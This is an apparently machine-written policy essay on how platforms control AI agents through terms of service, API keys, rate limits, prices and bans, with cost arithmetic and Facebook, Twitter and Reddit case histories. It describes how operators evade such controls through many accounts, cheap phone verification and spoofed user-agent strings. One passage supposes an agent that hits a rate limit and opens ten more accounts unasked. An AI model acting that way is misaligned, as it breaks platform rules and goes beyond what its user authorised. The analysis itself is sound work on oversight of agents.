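# Platform access terms as a control on autonomous AI agents

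## How platforms grant, limit and withdraw access

Platform access terms are the contract rules, technical limits and prices under which an online service lets people or software use it. A platform here is any service that others reach through accounts, web pages or a software interface, such as Amazon, Reddit or WhatsApp. For most of the web's history, visitors were people and fairly simple programs. Since late 2024, companies have also released a growing number of AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

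An agent that orders groceries or answers messages usually does so on a platform owned by a company that can set conditions, slow the agent down or shut it out. Engineers and policy people call such a platform a control point, meaning a place where one party can allow, meter or refuse what another wants to do. If these powers work, they could restrain badly behaved agents without any new law. How well they work probably depends a great deal on whether the agent is a known company's product or one that nobody has identified.

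The conflict over access is easiest to see in online shopping. According to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026), Meta, OpenAI and other companies were rolling out agents that shop for customers in November 2026. Some retail sites accepted these agents, while others, including Amazon, blocked them.

### One order by two routes

An agent asked to buy running shoes can place the order through an interface the shop provides for software, or use the shop's website as a person would.

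The software interface is an API (application programming interface). It usually opens with a key or token, a secret string that accompanies every request and that the shop can cancel. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* shows what such an order looks like when the agent is ChatGPT. The spec belongs to an open standard that OpenAI, Meta and the payments company Stripe created, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page lists its parts, among them a way to pass payment tokens between buyer, agent and shop. ChatGPT first collects the buyer's address and payment details, as OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains, and then makes three calls to the shop's servers:

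1. The first call creates a checkout session. It carries the list of items and, optionally, the buyer's details and address. The shop answers with the basket as it stands in its own records: prices, tax, delivery options and any error, such as shoes that are out of stock.
2. The second call changes something, for instance the delivery method, and the shop recalculates the total.
3. The third call carries the payment data. The shop charges the buyer through its own payment company and creates the order, or it returns the error that prevented the sale.

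Each call also includes the API key, a timestamp, a digital signature and a user-agent string, which identifies the calling browser or program, in this case as "ChatGPT". The shop therefore knows which company is calling before it reads the order, and can reject the call. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the shop itself issues the token and checks it on every request, so cancelling the token ends the agent's access from the next request. The shop can also accept calls only from the internet addresses that OpenAI publishes for this purpose, as OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* recommends. Later in the order, it can decline an address or a payment. The shop cannot see the conversation behind the order. No field in the three calls contains the user's instructions, so the shop cannot tell whether the agent understood them.

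On the website route, a browser agent operates a web browser, often inside the user's own logged-in account. One example is a Chrome extension from the AI company Anthropic. *Claude in Chrome* describes how the company's model, Claude, reads a page and then clicks, types or fills in forms on sites where the user has already signed in. The extension needs a Chrome permission called "debugger", which, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, lets Claude press buttons, enter text and take screenshots. To buy the shoes, such an agent opens the product page, adds a pair to the basket, goes to the checkout, where the user's address and card are already on file, and places the order.

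A shop does not issue an API key to an agent that works through a customer's browser. It sees only the customer's session, coming from the customer's own computer, and has to infer from the browser's user-agent string and the visitor's behaviour whether an agent is acting. The string may not help. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in 2025, the programmer Simon Willison found that its user-agent string was identical to that of the latest ordinary Chrome on a Mac. The shop can still refuse at every step by withholding the product page, demanding a fresh login, holding the payment or cancelling the order afterwards. But if it has guessed wrong, it turns away a human shopper. Refusing an API request carries no such risk, because every API caller is software.

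The two routes also differ in who authorises the agent. On the API route, the platform grants access under an agreement with a developer. On the website route, the agent relies on delegation from the user, who authorises it to do what the user is entitled to do. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a narrow right to delegate, which the user can revoke. The agent must act in the user's name and within the user's existing permissions, and the right covers only how someone uses an account. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a lawsuit over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon, raised the question of whether a platform must honour such an authorisation.

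### Promises, barriers and threats

Platforms have many ways to control access by software. Some work only if the software's operator chooses to comply, others block requests, and a few make continued access burdensome.

Terms of service are promises that a user makes by using a site. They commonly include clauses against bots, scraping (using software to collect data from pages made for human readers) or sharing login details. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) also contain a section on agents, covering any software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. An agent must put the word "Agent" and its own name in the user-agent string of every request. It may not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing or solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to tell people from computers), and it must answer truthfully if a prompt asks whether it is human. It must also stay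 off the site once Amazon has asked it to. Amazon kept the section when it revised the document in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026).

Developer and business agreements do the same for companies that connect their software to a platform. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* required sellers' agents to identify themselves, follow a new Agent Policy and cease access on request, and treated continued use as acceptance. One seller replied that "automated software" could cover the ordinary programs sellers use to fetch new orders. The concern is fair because broad wording gives a platform grounds to act against almost any tool, whether or not the platform intends this.

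A site's operator can use a robots.txt file to list the automated visitors it wants to keep out, but the file blocks nothing by itself. In November 2025, Amazon edited its file after OpenAI added a shopping research feature to ChatGPT. ChatGPT could then no longer read Amazon's product pages, according to TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent*. This required OpenAI's cooperation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found six whose makers state that their crawlers respect robots.txt and 16 with no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or their methods of web access. Perplexity, an AI search company, argues that the file does not apply to an assistant fetching pages for a user, since a human assistant could do the same.

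User-agent strings belong with the promises too, because any program can send any label. Amazon's naming rule therefore works only on the honest, and PPC Land makes the point that the bans on imitating humans and solving CAPTCHAs have to do most of the enforcing. (A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake, but few agents send one.)

Keys and tokens are strong barriers, since a request without a valid key gets nothing. They also make revocation easy. A platform can revoke access it has already given by cancelling a key, closing an account or sending a legal notice.

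A rate limit caps how many requests one account, key or address may make in a given time. It slows an agent without excluding it. Software that exceeds the limit receives a standard error code. For example, the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API*, which covers the order updates that a shop sends back, lists code 429 for "rate limited". Agent traffic gives platforms a practical reason to want such caps. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that some platforms said an agent answering a single query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human user, though that figure is hearsay and not a measurement. The weakness of a rate limit is that it applies to each account, key or address separately, so an operator with fifty accounts has fifty allowances.

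Platforms can also limit access by charging for it. A platform may charge for each API call or, under the "pay-per-crawl" schemes now offered to publishers, for each page a program fetches. Charging restrains only visitors the platform could have refused anyway, because anyone who can get in unrecognised has no reason to pay.

On the website itself, the main barrier is the anti-bot system, software that tries to recognise automated visitors and block or challenge them. Pattison and colleagues list the usual signals as the user-agent string, the reputation of the visitor's internet address, traces of a browser running without a screen, and request rates that no human could reach. These signals worked well against scrapers but work less well against an agent that drives a real browser. OpenClaw, open-source software first released in November 2025, lets people run agents on a model of their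 choice, and these agents can take over a browser in which the user has already logged in. Some sites also mistake agents for scrapers, according to Parvez (2026) in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, so a blocked agent does not always mean that the site's owner decided to block it.

Account bans and cease-and-desist letters are threats. A ban blocks access once the platform imposes it, but it works mostly by deterring users, who may lose years of purchases or followers. Nikita Bier, head of product at X, threatened to ban any user who experimented with OpenClaw-style automation. Amazon reserves the right in its terms to close accounts at its "sole discretion". A cease-and-desist letter is a formal demand to stop, and it implies that a lawsuit will follow if the recipient doesn't. In the United States, the lawsuit may rest on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act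 (CFAA), an anti-hacking law that forbids access to computers without authorization, and a letter helps to show that the platform had withdrawn any permission. A letter needs an addressee, such as Meta, which refused to keep its shopping agent off Amazon's site. Amazon then blocked shoppers who used the agent, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*.

### Two gates

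Like the shop, the company that supplies the agent's model can stop the purchase. An agent needs a model to decide what to do next, and its developer usually buys access to one from a model provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that almost all of its 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. At each step, the agent sends the provider a description of its situation and receives an action in return, so the provider can halt the work by refusing to answer or by cancelling the developer's API key.

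Providers also restrict particular actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the things Claude may not do even with the user's permission, which conflicts with the product page, where Claude can make purchases once the user approves them. Under either rule, the model provider's restrictions can stop an order for running shoes without the shop noticing the agent.

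The model provider and the platform can each block an agent, but they have different information about it. The provider can see the instruction and the agent's steps across many sites, while a shop can see the customer's account history and whether the payment looks fraudulent. A shop's refusal stops the agent only at that shop, whereas a provider's refusal stops it everywhere, at least until the operator switches models. Switching can be easy, since nine of the 30 agents in the Index let users choose among providers. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, only the platform can block the agent.

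### When access terms can constrain an agent

For a platform's terms to change what an agent does, four conditions have to hold. They serve as tests for the evidence.

1. The agent must need the platform. An agent with orders to message a user's WhatsApp contacts cannot go elsewhere, but one that may buy shoes anywhere can simply leave. In September 2026 Amazon banned Meta's Muse assistant while Shopify, which hosts online stores for other merchants, welcomed it, according to Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*.
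2. The platform must be able to recognise the agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only seven of 30 agents had stable user-agent strings and address ranges that their makers publish for verification. Six used Chrome-like strings and home or local internet addresses, which makes their traffic resemble a person's.
3. Refusal must hold, technically or in law. If an agent can return the next day from a new address, the block has failed, unless a court will order the operator to stop.
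4. Going round must cost more than complying. The cost of going round includes engineering time, paid relays through home internet connections, lost accounts and the risk of a lawsuit. Complying may mean a fee, slower work or giving up the task. Pattison and colleagues think that ways round a new defence soon follow it, which, if right, makes this the hardest test to keep passing.

A well-known company's product will tend to meet the last three conditions, because the company has an address for legal letters and money to lose, and its engineers cannot easily hide a product that it advertises. If an agent is unidentified, the platform cannot send its operator a legal letter, and a ban may remove only one disposable account. The platform can then rely only on its technical barriers.

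### Commercial reasons for refusal

Even a platform that meets all four conditions may use its power for ends unrelated to safety. Amazon's advertising business, which depends on shoppers seeing sponsored listings, took in $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land. A shopper whose agent goes straight to the product doesn't see those listings. Amazon also has its own agent, which buys from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers, according to The Information. *Amazon, Shopify Seen Using Code To Block AI Agents*, a MediaPost commentary, says Amazon and Shopify block outside agents because they are developing their own.

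Pattison and colleagues try to separate good grounds for refusing access from bad ones. They accept server load, fraud, third-party privacy and dangers such as an agent buying controlled substances. They reject protecting a competitive position and are inclined to reject protecting advertising revenue. They argue from the consumer's side, and a platform that funds its free pages with advertising would judge these grounds differently. Outsiders often cannot tell which ground a platform is acting on because, as Zhang and Xu observe, the same technical restriction can serve both safety and exclusion. Amazon's terms do not require it to give a reason. A shop with the same discretion that earned a commission on agents' orders could admit an agent whose safety nobody had tested.

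## What rate limits, prices and penalties can do in principle

Arithmetic alone is enough to work out some of what rate limits, prices and penalties can do. On that basis, they should work fairly well against bulk data collection and much less well against an agent running a single errand.

### The token bucket

Platforms often set rate limits with a token bucket. The platform keeps a notional bucket for each caller and adds tokens at a steady rate r, up to a capacity B. Each request uses one token, and when the bucket is empty the platform refuses the request or makes it wait. Amazon's *Usage Plans and Rate Limits* describes such a bucket for the API that sellers' software uses. In its example, the bucket holds at most two tokens and gains one a second. Two requests a tenth of a second apart succeed, but a third immediately after them fails because the next token has not yet been added.

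The rule limits how many requests one identity can make. The bucket holds at most B tokens at the start of any period of length t, and the platform adds at most r·t more during it, so the identity can make at most B + r·t requests. *Controlled-Load Network* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard, requires traffic to respect the same bound over every period. Because the platform discards any overflow, a caller who stays idle all night cannot save up more than B requests for the morning.

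*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, points out that rates and capacities add up across callers. If each identity has a bucket with capacity B and refill rate r, N identities can make up to N·(B + r·t) requests in time t. Amazon deliberately allows this by keeping a separate bucket for most pairs of seller and application, so that a developer's throughput "grows naturally" with its clients.

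Suppose a shop limits each account with a token bucket that holds 100 requests and refills at 100 a minute, and each page takes one request. Starting with a full bucket, an agent could open 40 pages at once without reaching the limit, and it could make up to 1,100 requests over ten minutes. Even if agents generate 20 times a human user's traffic, as some platforms told Pattison and colleagues, an errand that takes a person 40 pages would take an agent 800, which is still within the limit if the agent spreads them over the ten minutes.

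A collector who wants 10 million pages a day hits the limit and needs 70 accounts, because each account can fetch at most 100 + 100 × 1,440 = 144,100 pages in a day.

The shop could make this harder by cutting the limit to three requests a minute. The collector would then need more than 2,300 accounts, but the shop would also turn away any person who opened 40 pages in ten minutes. Adding a second, slower bucket would block fewer legitimate users. The textbook chapter gives examples of senders who must satisfy two buckets, one for the peak rate and one for the long-run average. If the shop kept its limit of 100 requests a minute and added an average limit of 10,000 a day, the collector would need about 1,000 accounts in the long run, while ordinary shoppers and the agent that opens 40 pages would be unaffected.

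Rate limits restrict how much an agent does, not what it does, so no choice of B and r prevents a single harmful act. A fraudulent message uses one token, like any other message, and goes through. The platform can set a separate limit for each operation, as Amazon does, but if it allows two purchases a day, the first two harmful purchases still succeed.

Rate limits are more useful against harm that grows with repetition. An agent stuck in a loop might send messages as fast as the platform allows. If the platform takes ten minutes to notice and revoke access, a limit of 100 messages a minute lets through up to 1,100. A limit of one a minute with a burst allowance of five lets through up to 15. The limit works whether or not anyone meant the agent to send the messages.

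### What a price adds

Splitting the work among many accounts defeats a rate limit but not a price, since 70 accounts that each pay for what they use pay the same total as one. X, formerly Twitter, changed from one method towards the other in April 2026. It replaced flat API plans at $200 and $5,000, which had tight rate limits, with charges per use, as Duong (2026) reported in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*. By July, X charged $0.005 for each post read, according to OpenTweet's *X API Pay-Per-Use* (2026). At that rate an agent pays 20 cents to read 40 posts, while a collector pays $50,000 for ten million. (X also caps these plans at 3 million post reads a month, so anyone who wanted ten million a day would need a larger contract or about a hundred accounts.)

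A platform can also charge different prices for different actions. OpenTweet lists a charge of $0.015 for publishing a post and $0.20 if the post contains a link. Publishing 100,000 posts with links would cost $20,000, which is probably enough to make most spam campaigns unprofitable. A single fraudulent link would still cost only 20 cents, so the charge does little to deter an agent that needs to deceive only one person.

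### Why identities multiply

A rate limit can restrain the collector only if the platform can tell that the 70 accounts belong to one operator. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) explains why it is hard for a computer to tell whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties when it communicates with them only through messages. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack.

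Without a trusted authority, the computer can test the strangers itself or accept the word of those it has already admitted. A test must be something one party cannot do twice, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest party can pass as ρ parties. A website that wants to admit people with old phones must therefore set puzzles easy enough for those phones, and a data centre can solve many of these at once. If the tests do not all take place at the same time, the attacker can present any number of identities, because the same machine can solve one puzzle after another. This seems to apply to nearly every sign-up puzzle in use, since new customers sign up to a website one at a time.

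Vouching by existing members has similar weaknesses. If the computer admits anyone for whom q members vouch, attackers who get q identities accepted can vouch for as many more as they like. If members check newcomers at different times, even one weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of q members and get all those identities admitted. Douceur concluded that large systems need an authority that vouches for one identity per party.

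A platform has authority over its accounts but does not know who opens them, so it usually relies on another party, such as a phone company or a bank, to vouch for them. Douceur warned that unrelated changes can undermine this reliance. His example was a proposed privacy feature of the internet's addressing system, which would have weakened any scheme that treated an address as proof of identity. Proper certification is expensive. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, someone must check uniqueness manually or in person, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

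Phone numbers are an example of how cheap the borrowed kind can be. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what vendors charge for the text-message verification needed to open a fake account. The global average was $0.12 for Amazon, $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. At the Amazon price, the collector's 70 accounts would cost $8.40, and the 1,000 needed with the slower bucket would cost $120. Prices also vary by country, averaging $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules.

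These figures understate the cost, because some verifications fail and some platforms ban an internet address after a failed attempt. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%.

Platforms can also make an extra identity less useful without proving who owns it. For some operations, Amazon bases a seller's request allowance on the type, size and behaviour of their business, and making more requests does not raise it. A newly bought account has no business history, so it would presumably get a small allowance.

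None of this helps against a browser agent working in its user's own account. The identity is genuine, and the phone company has confirmed the person who holds it, but it has not checked the software now using the account.

### When evasion pays

An operator who can get round a rule still has to decide whether it is worthwhile. Let W be the cost of the workaround, F the penalty, p the chance that the operator actually has to pay it, and C the cost of complying. C includes fees and delay and, if the platform forbids the task altogether, everything the task would have earned. An operator who cares only about expected money goes round the rule when

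W + p·F < C

This reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. In his model, people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. An offence that brings income Y has an expected utility of p·U(Y − F) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where U measures how much the offender values a sum of money. For someone indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − p·F. If the task earns Y either way, evading leaves Y − W − p·F and complying leaves Y − C, which gives the inequality.

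The January 2026 version of X's terms of service sets damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks the terms by accessing more than a million posts in 24 hours, according to ConductAtlas' *Liquidated Damages for Excessive Post Access*, an entry on a site that tracks such documents. Suppose a collector wants ten million posts in one day. The penalty for taking them in breach of the terms is $150,000. Complying costs $50,000, if a larger contract charges the same per post as the ordinary API rate. Assume the workaround costs $5,000 for accounts, internet addresses and an engineer's time. Evasion is then cheaper on average than complying if p, the chance of having to pay the penalty, is below 30%.

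| Case | Workaround (W) | Penalty (F) | Compliance (C) | Evasion pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | 30% |
| Workaround costs four times as much | $20,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | 20% |
| Platform doubles the penalty | $5,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 | 15% |
| Platform halves its price | $5,000 | $150,000 | $25,000 | 13% |
| Platform doubles its price | $5,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | 63% |
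| Platform can only close the 70 accounts | $5,000 | $7 | $50,000 | any value |

A higher API price restrains operators who comply, but it also gives everyone a stronger reason not to comply. A lower price does the opposite. *Reddit API Pricing 2026* (Bundzylo, 2026) reports that Reddit announced a price of $0.24 per 1,000 calls in 2023. At that price, ten million calls would cost $2,400, which is less than the cost of the assumed workaround. Becker similarly argues that better-paid legal work reduces the incentive to commit crime.

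For an operator indifferent to risk, only the product p·F matters, so a platform could halve the chance of detection and double the penalty without weakening deterrence. This would save money, because detection is expensive and writing a larger penalty into a contract costs almost nothing. But Becker showed that people who dislike risk are deterred more by a higher penalty than by a proportionally equal rise in the chance of detection, and that the reverse holds for people who enjoy risk. A large company with a legal department probably dislikes risk, so a small chance of a huge claim may be enough to deter it. An anonymous operator can lose only what the platform can reach, which reduces the penalty to the $7 in the table's last row.

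Using many accounts also weakens the penalty. Each of the 70 accounts would read about 143,000 posts a day, far below the one-million threshold in X's clause, so X would have to show that one operator ran them all. With more accounts, the platform is more likely to catch at least one. If each account independently had a 5% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one would be 97%. But the operator would expect to lose only three or four accounts, worth less than 40 cents in total, unless one of them led investigators to the rest.

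On a single errand, the sums are smaller, and the risk of a ban may be enough to deter the user. Suppose a user saves $5 worth of time by letting an agent shop where the terms forbid it, and would pay $500 to keep an account with years of purchases in it. The workaround is free because the browser is already logged in. The user does better to comply once the chance of a ban exceeds 1%. Someone using a 12-cent throwaway account would still gain from breaking the terms, even if the platform closed the account every time.

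### Who bears the penalty

So far the person who decides has also been the person who pays. With agents this often isn't so.

A developer who is penalized can change every copy of the product with one decision, for instance by slowing its requests or keeping it off certain sites. If the penalty instead falls on the user, as with an account ban, the user can stop using the agent but usually cannot change how it works. The developer then loses only some customers. Zhang and Xu include this limited effect on the developer in their economic model of delegation.

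X tries to close the gap with joint and several liability, which lets it claim the whole sum from any one of the people responsible. According to ConductAtlas, this liability extends to users who induce or facilitate a violation. A wide clause also deters people who pose little danger. When X introduced the damages in November 2024, the Knight Institute (2024), a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, said the new terms would stifle independent research.

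An agent can break a rule without anyone deciding to. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare prices, and the agent might hit a rate limit and open ten more accounts to finish the job. The user would not have weighed the workaround against the penalty, and the agent has no money to lose.

A penalty can still give the operator a reason to supervise the agent. If supervision costs $2 a task and cuts the chance of a breach from 1% to 0.1%, it is worth buying only if the expected penalty for a breach exceeds $2 ÷ 0.009, or about $222. An operator who values an account at $500 would therefore pay for supervision if the platform closed the account after at least 45% of breaches, but an operator with a throwaway account would not pay even if every breach led to closure.

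### Quantities that need measuring

Whether real operators fall above or below the inequality's break-even point depends heavily on p, which varies widely between platforms. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports that in late 2025 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought over 100,000 units of fake engagement for about 252 euros, delivered by more than 30,000 fake accounts. The social network VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts identified there, but most of the platforms tested left the majority active four weeks later. These rates may not apply to AI agents, since an agent that only reads pages is harder to notice than an account that posts fake comments.

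Becker's theory alone could not settle whether the certainty or the severity of punishment deters more. He turned to estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich from US state data on seven felonies. In these estimates, the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. People who run AI agents may respond differently, and they act on the chance of punishment they perceive, which could be far from the true one. The inequality also leaves out what deterred operators do next. Some will pay or give up the task, and others will take it to a platform with looser terms.

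## What happened when platforms closed their APIs

Between 2014 and 2023, Facebook, Twitter and Reddit each withdrew API access that outside developers relied on. The developers' responses are evidence of how people react when a platform tightens its terms. The closures were natural experiments. Nobody staged them for research, but they changed the rules on known dates, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after. They are weak experiments because the platforms changed other things around the same time and rarely left a similar group untouched for comparison. They also affected ordinary apps rather than AI agents, though the platforms used the same powers that they now have over agents.

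### Facebook withdraws friends' data

Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007. From 2010, the first version of its Graph API gave an app data about the person who installed it and about that person's friends, who had not consented. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), the data included friends' birthdays, photos and work histories, and by 2014 more than 13,000 apps were requesting friends' data every day. Facebook generally did not vet the developers, who only had to tick a box accepting its rules.

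By August 2013, Facebook had decided to stop apps from getting data about a user's friends through that user. It wrote in an internal document that "users should not be able to act as a proxy" for access to friends who had shown no interest in the app. Browser agents raise the same problem, since a user who lets one read their inbox also gives it other people's messages.

On April 30, 2014, Facebook announced limits on the data apps could get about a user's friends. New apps lost access to this data at once, while existing apps had a year to adapt. After that, App Developer Magazine explained, an app that asked for a user's friends would receive only those who also used the app. The change ended some products. CloudSponge's *Facebook Integration is Winding Down* (2015) describes how a contact-importing service got empty results from Facebook after May 4, 2015, and saw no more value in keeping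 Facebook as a source.

Two days before the deadline, Facebook reported that its staff had reviewed more than 40,000 apps, and that apps using the new login requested 50% fewer permissions on average (Cross, 2015, *What to Expect on April 30*). Part of that drop was automatic, because Facebook had abolished some of the permissions. The figure also leaves out apps that had not yet moved to the new system.

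Some developers kept their access without users knowing. SC Magazine reported that Facebook told Congress in 2018 it had given 61 developers extra time, less than six months in all but one case. The Department of Justice alleged that more than two dozen developers had private arrangements, a few of which lasted until June 2018. It also alleged that in 2013 Facebook considered basing developers' access on whether they spent at least $250,000 on its mobile advertising. Terms enforced that way would restrict a platform's biggest customers least.

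### Data that revocation could not recall

The year's notice made existing apps more valuable than new ones. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, already had an app on the platform. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), the app made him an appealing partner for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In June 2014, five weeks after Facebook's announcement, Kogan's company agreed to collect profiles for one of the consultancy's affiliates. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people authorised the app, which also took data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. The buyers spent more than $500,000 on the project, about a cent per profile. Kogan's company made its last delivery in May 2015, just after the API closed.

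Facebook removed the app in 2015 and demanded that everyone who had received the data destroy it. According to *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* (Grewal, 2018), Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and another recipient certified that they had destroyed it. In March 2018, Facebook received reports that some of the data had not been destroyed. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission stated that other people or companies still had the data, or models built on it.

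Cancelling a developer's token does not remove the data already downloaded to the developer's servers. *CanaryTrap* (2020), a paper on detecting misuse of such data, calls this essentially perpetual access. To get data back, a platform has to know who holds it and then obtain a promise, an audit or a court order. The Department of Justice alleged that Facebook had no organised system for tracking the data it released and could not establish where most of it had gone. Revoking an AI agent's access likewise does not undo anything the agent has already read, sent or bought.

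Facebook later investigated millions of apps and suspended tens of thousands, which belonged to about 400 developers, according to *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation* (Archibong, 2019). These numbers are a poor measure of how much misuse the investigation stopped, because many of the suspended apps were still in testing and many developers had just not answered Facebook's questions. Facebook also banned the app myPersonality, which had shared data with researchers and companies and then refused an audit. The ban ended the app's access to Facebook but could not recover the data it had already shared.

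### The restrictions of April 2018

On April 4, 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica reports, Facebook cut off access for apps that used its Events and Groups APIs. *API and Other Platform Product Changes* (Archibong, 2018) announced the new rules only that day. Facebook also withdrew permissions covering religion, politics, relationships, education and work, and began blocking apps from the data of anyone who had not used them for 90 days.

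In a companion announcement, *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, Schroepfer (2018) estimated that Cambridge Analytica might have improperly received the data of up to 87 million people. He also said Facebook had disabled searching for people by phone number or email address. Scrapers had used this feature so heavily that he thought most users' public profiles could have been taken. Legitimate users lost the feature too, and in Bangladesh it had accounted for 7% of all searches.

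The sudden change also hurt legitimate businesses. Digiday's *‘A power play’* reports that some businesses closed, and quotes the founder of a marketing software company: "There was zero communication. Apps just stopped working." If a platform gives notice before revoking access, honest developers have time to adapt, but others also have time to collect as much data as they can.

Researchers also lost access. Bruns (2018), in *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, argued that the changes would reduce independent oversight of Facebook and make the real problem worse. Facebook's motives were probably mixed. It told the UK competition authority that it worried about privacy, spam and developers "free riding" on its investments, according to the authority's *Appendix J* on Facebook's platform. The authority noted that some apps competed with Facebook and that developers could become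 dependent on it. AI companies faced the same risk when WhatsApp banned general-purpose chatbots in 2025.

### Twitter ends free access

In 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk, Twitter banned third-party clients, which are apps that show a platform's content in another developer's design. Users caused no notable disruption in response, according to *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025). Twitter also ended free use of its API. The new plans ran from $100 a month for 10,000 posts to $5,000 a month for a million, according to *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025). *The Accountability Paradox* (2025), a study of API restrictions, reports that academics could previously collect 10 million posts a month. That many posts would cost $50,000 a month at the rate of the $5,000 plan.

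Many research projects stopped. *Social Bots* (2023), a review of bot detection, reports that researchers cancelled or suspended studies, including some on spammers and automated accounts. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) describes a study whose researchers lost free access partway through data collection. They also lost a data field that named the app used to post each tweet. That field gave the public a clue about which posts came from software, and a similar label would help people recognise AI agents today.

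Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete data they had already collected from its platform, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025). Such a threat could work against universities, but not against people Twitter could not identify.

It is unclear whether the closure reduced the number of automated accounts, but it did make hobby bots more expensive. *The Botization of Science* (2023), a study of bots that share research papers, warns that its findings may no longer hold because people can't build bots on Twitter for free. Outsiders need API data to identify bots, so the closure also took away their main way of measuring its effect. It affected only bots that used the API, which were probably the easiest to find because Twitter could already identify them by their keys. Bots that posted through the website as if they were people didn't need a key. Even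 with good counts, the effect of the closure would be hard to isolate because Musk's takeover brought many other changes.

Mimizuka and colleagues give the best account of what researchers did next. They collected 180 survey responses and interviewed 19 researchers between October 2024 and February 2025, asking mainly about the data access that EU law now requires very large platforms to provide. Most of those who had applied for access had been rejected or had heard nothing. Of the 26 recorded reasons for not applying to X (formerly Twitter), 15 were problems with the application process and one was lack of interest. The respondents were volunteers, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to take part, so the survey is better evidence of what the obstacles were than of how many researchers faced them.

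### Reddit's prices and Apollo's bill

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for heavy use of its API. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the main reason was that AI companies had been training language models on Reddit comments for free. From July 1, an app that identified itself through Reddit's login system could make 100 calls a minute without paying and buy more at $0.24 per 1,000.

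The best-known app to shut down was Apollo, a phone client for Reddit with about 900,000 daily users. Reddit had quoted its developer, Christian Selig, $12,000 for 50 million requests. In a post quoted by 512 Pixels, Selig worked out that Apollo's 7 billion requests in the previous month would have cost about $1.7 million at that price.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price per call | $12,000 ÷ 50 million | $0.00024 |
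| Apollo's monthly bill | 7 billion × $0.00024 | $1.68 million |
| Apollo's yearly bill | $1.68 million × 12 | $20.2 million |
| Monthly cost of an average user | 344 calls a day × 30 days × $0.00024 | $2.48 |

Apollo averaged about 160,000 requests a minute, too many to fit within the free limit. It also could not easily pass the cost on to users. Selig wrote that the cost of $2.50 a month was more than double what subscribers paid, so he would lose money even if he kept only subscribers. He closed the app at the end of June.

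The price was high compared with what Reddit earned from its own users. At $2.48 a month, an average Apollo user would have cost Selig about $30 a year. Waltenberger and colleagues put Reddit's advertising income at about $12 a year per daily user. Apollo's users may have been more active than most, and so worth more to advertisers, but given the gap, the price probably did more than make up for lost advertising. In a call that Selig transcribed, he told Reddit, mostly as a joke, that if Apollo cost it $20 million a year, it could pay him $10 million to go away.

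Huffman disputed Selig's estimate, according to Fortune (2023), and Reddit said that 98% of apps would still have free access as long as they made no money and stayed below the limit. A price per call mainly affects software that serves many people at once. At Reddit's rate, 800 requests, the pessimistic figure used earlier for an AI agent's shopping errand, would cost 19 cents. They would cost nothing if the agent qualified for free access and spread them over eight minutes.

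### What the closure did to Reddit

Waltenberger and colleagues studied the users of six Reddit clients that shut down. Reddit's API does not show which app someone is using, so they took the 9,125 people who had posted in the clients' own forums between January and November 2023 and collected 5.4 million of their comments. They compared February to May with August to November. The average number of them active each day fell by 22%, from 3,263 to 2,548, and their daily comments fell by 16%. On June 30, the day before the shutdown, 331 of them made their last comment, compared with about six on a normal day. Among people who had publicly threatened to leave, the number active each day fell by 45%.

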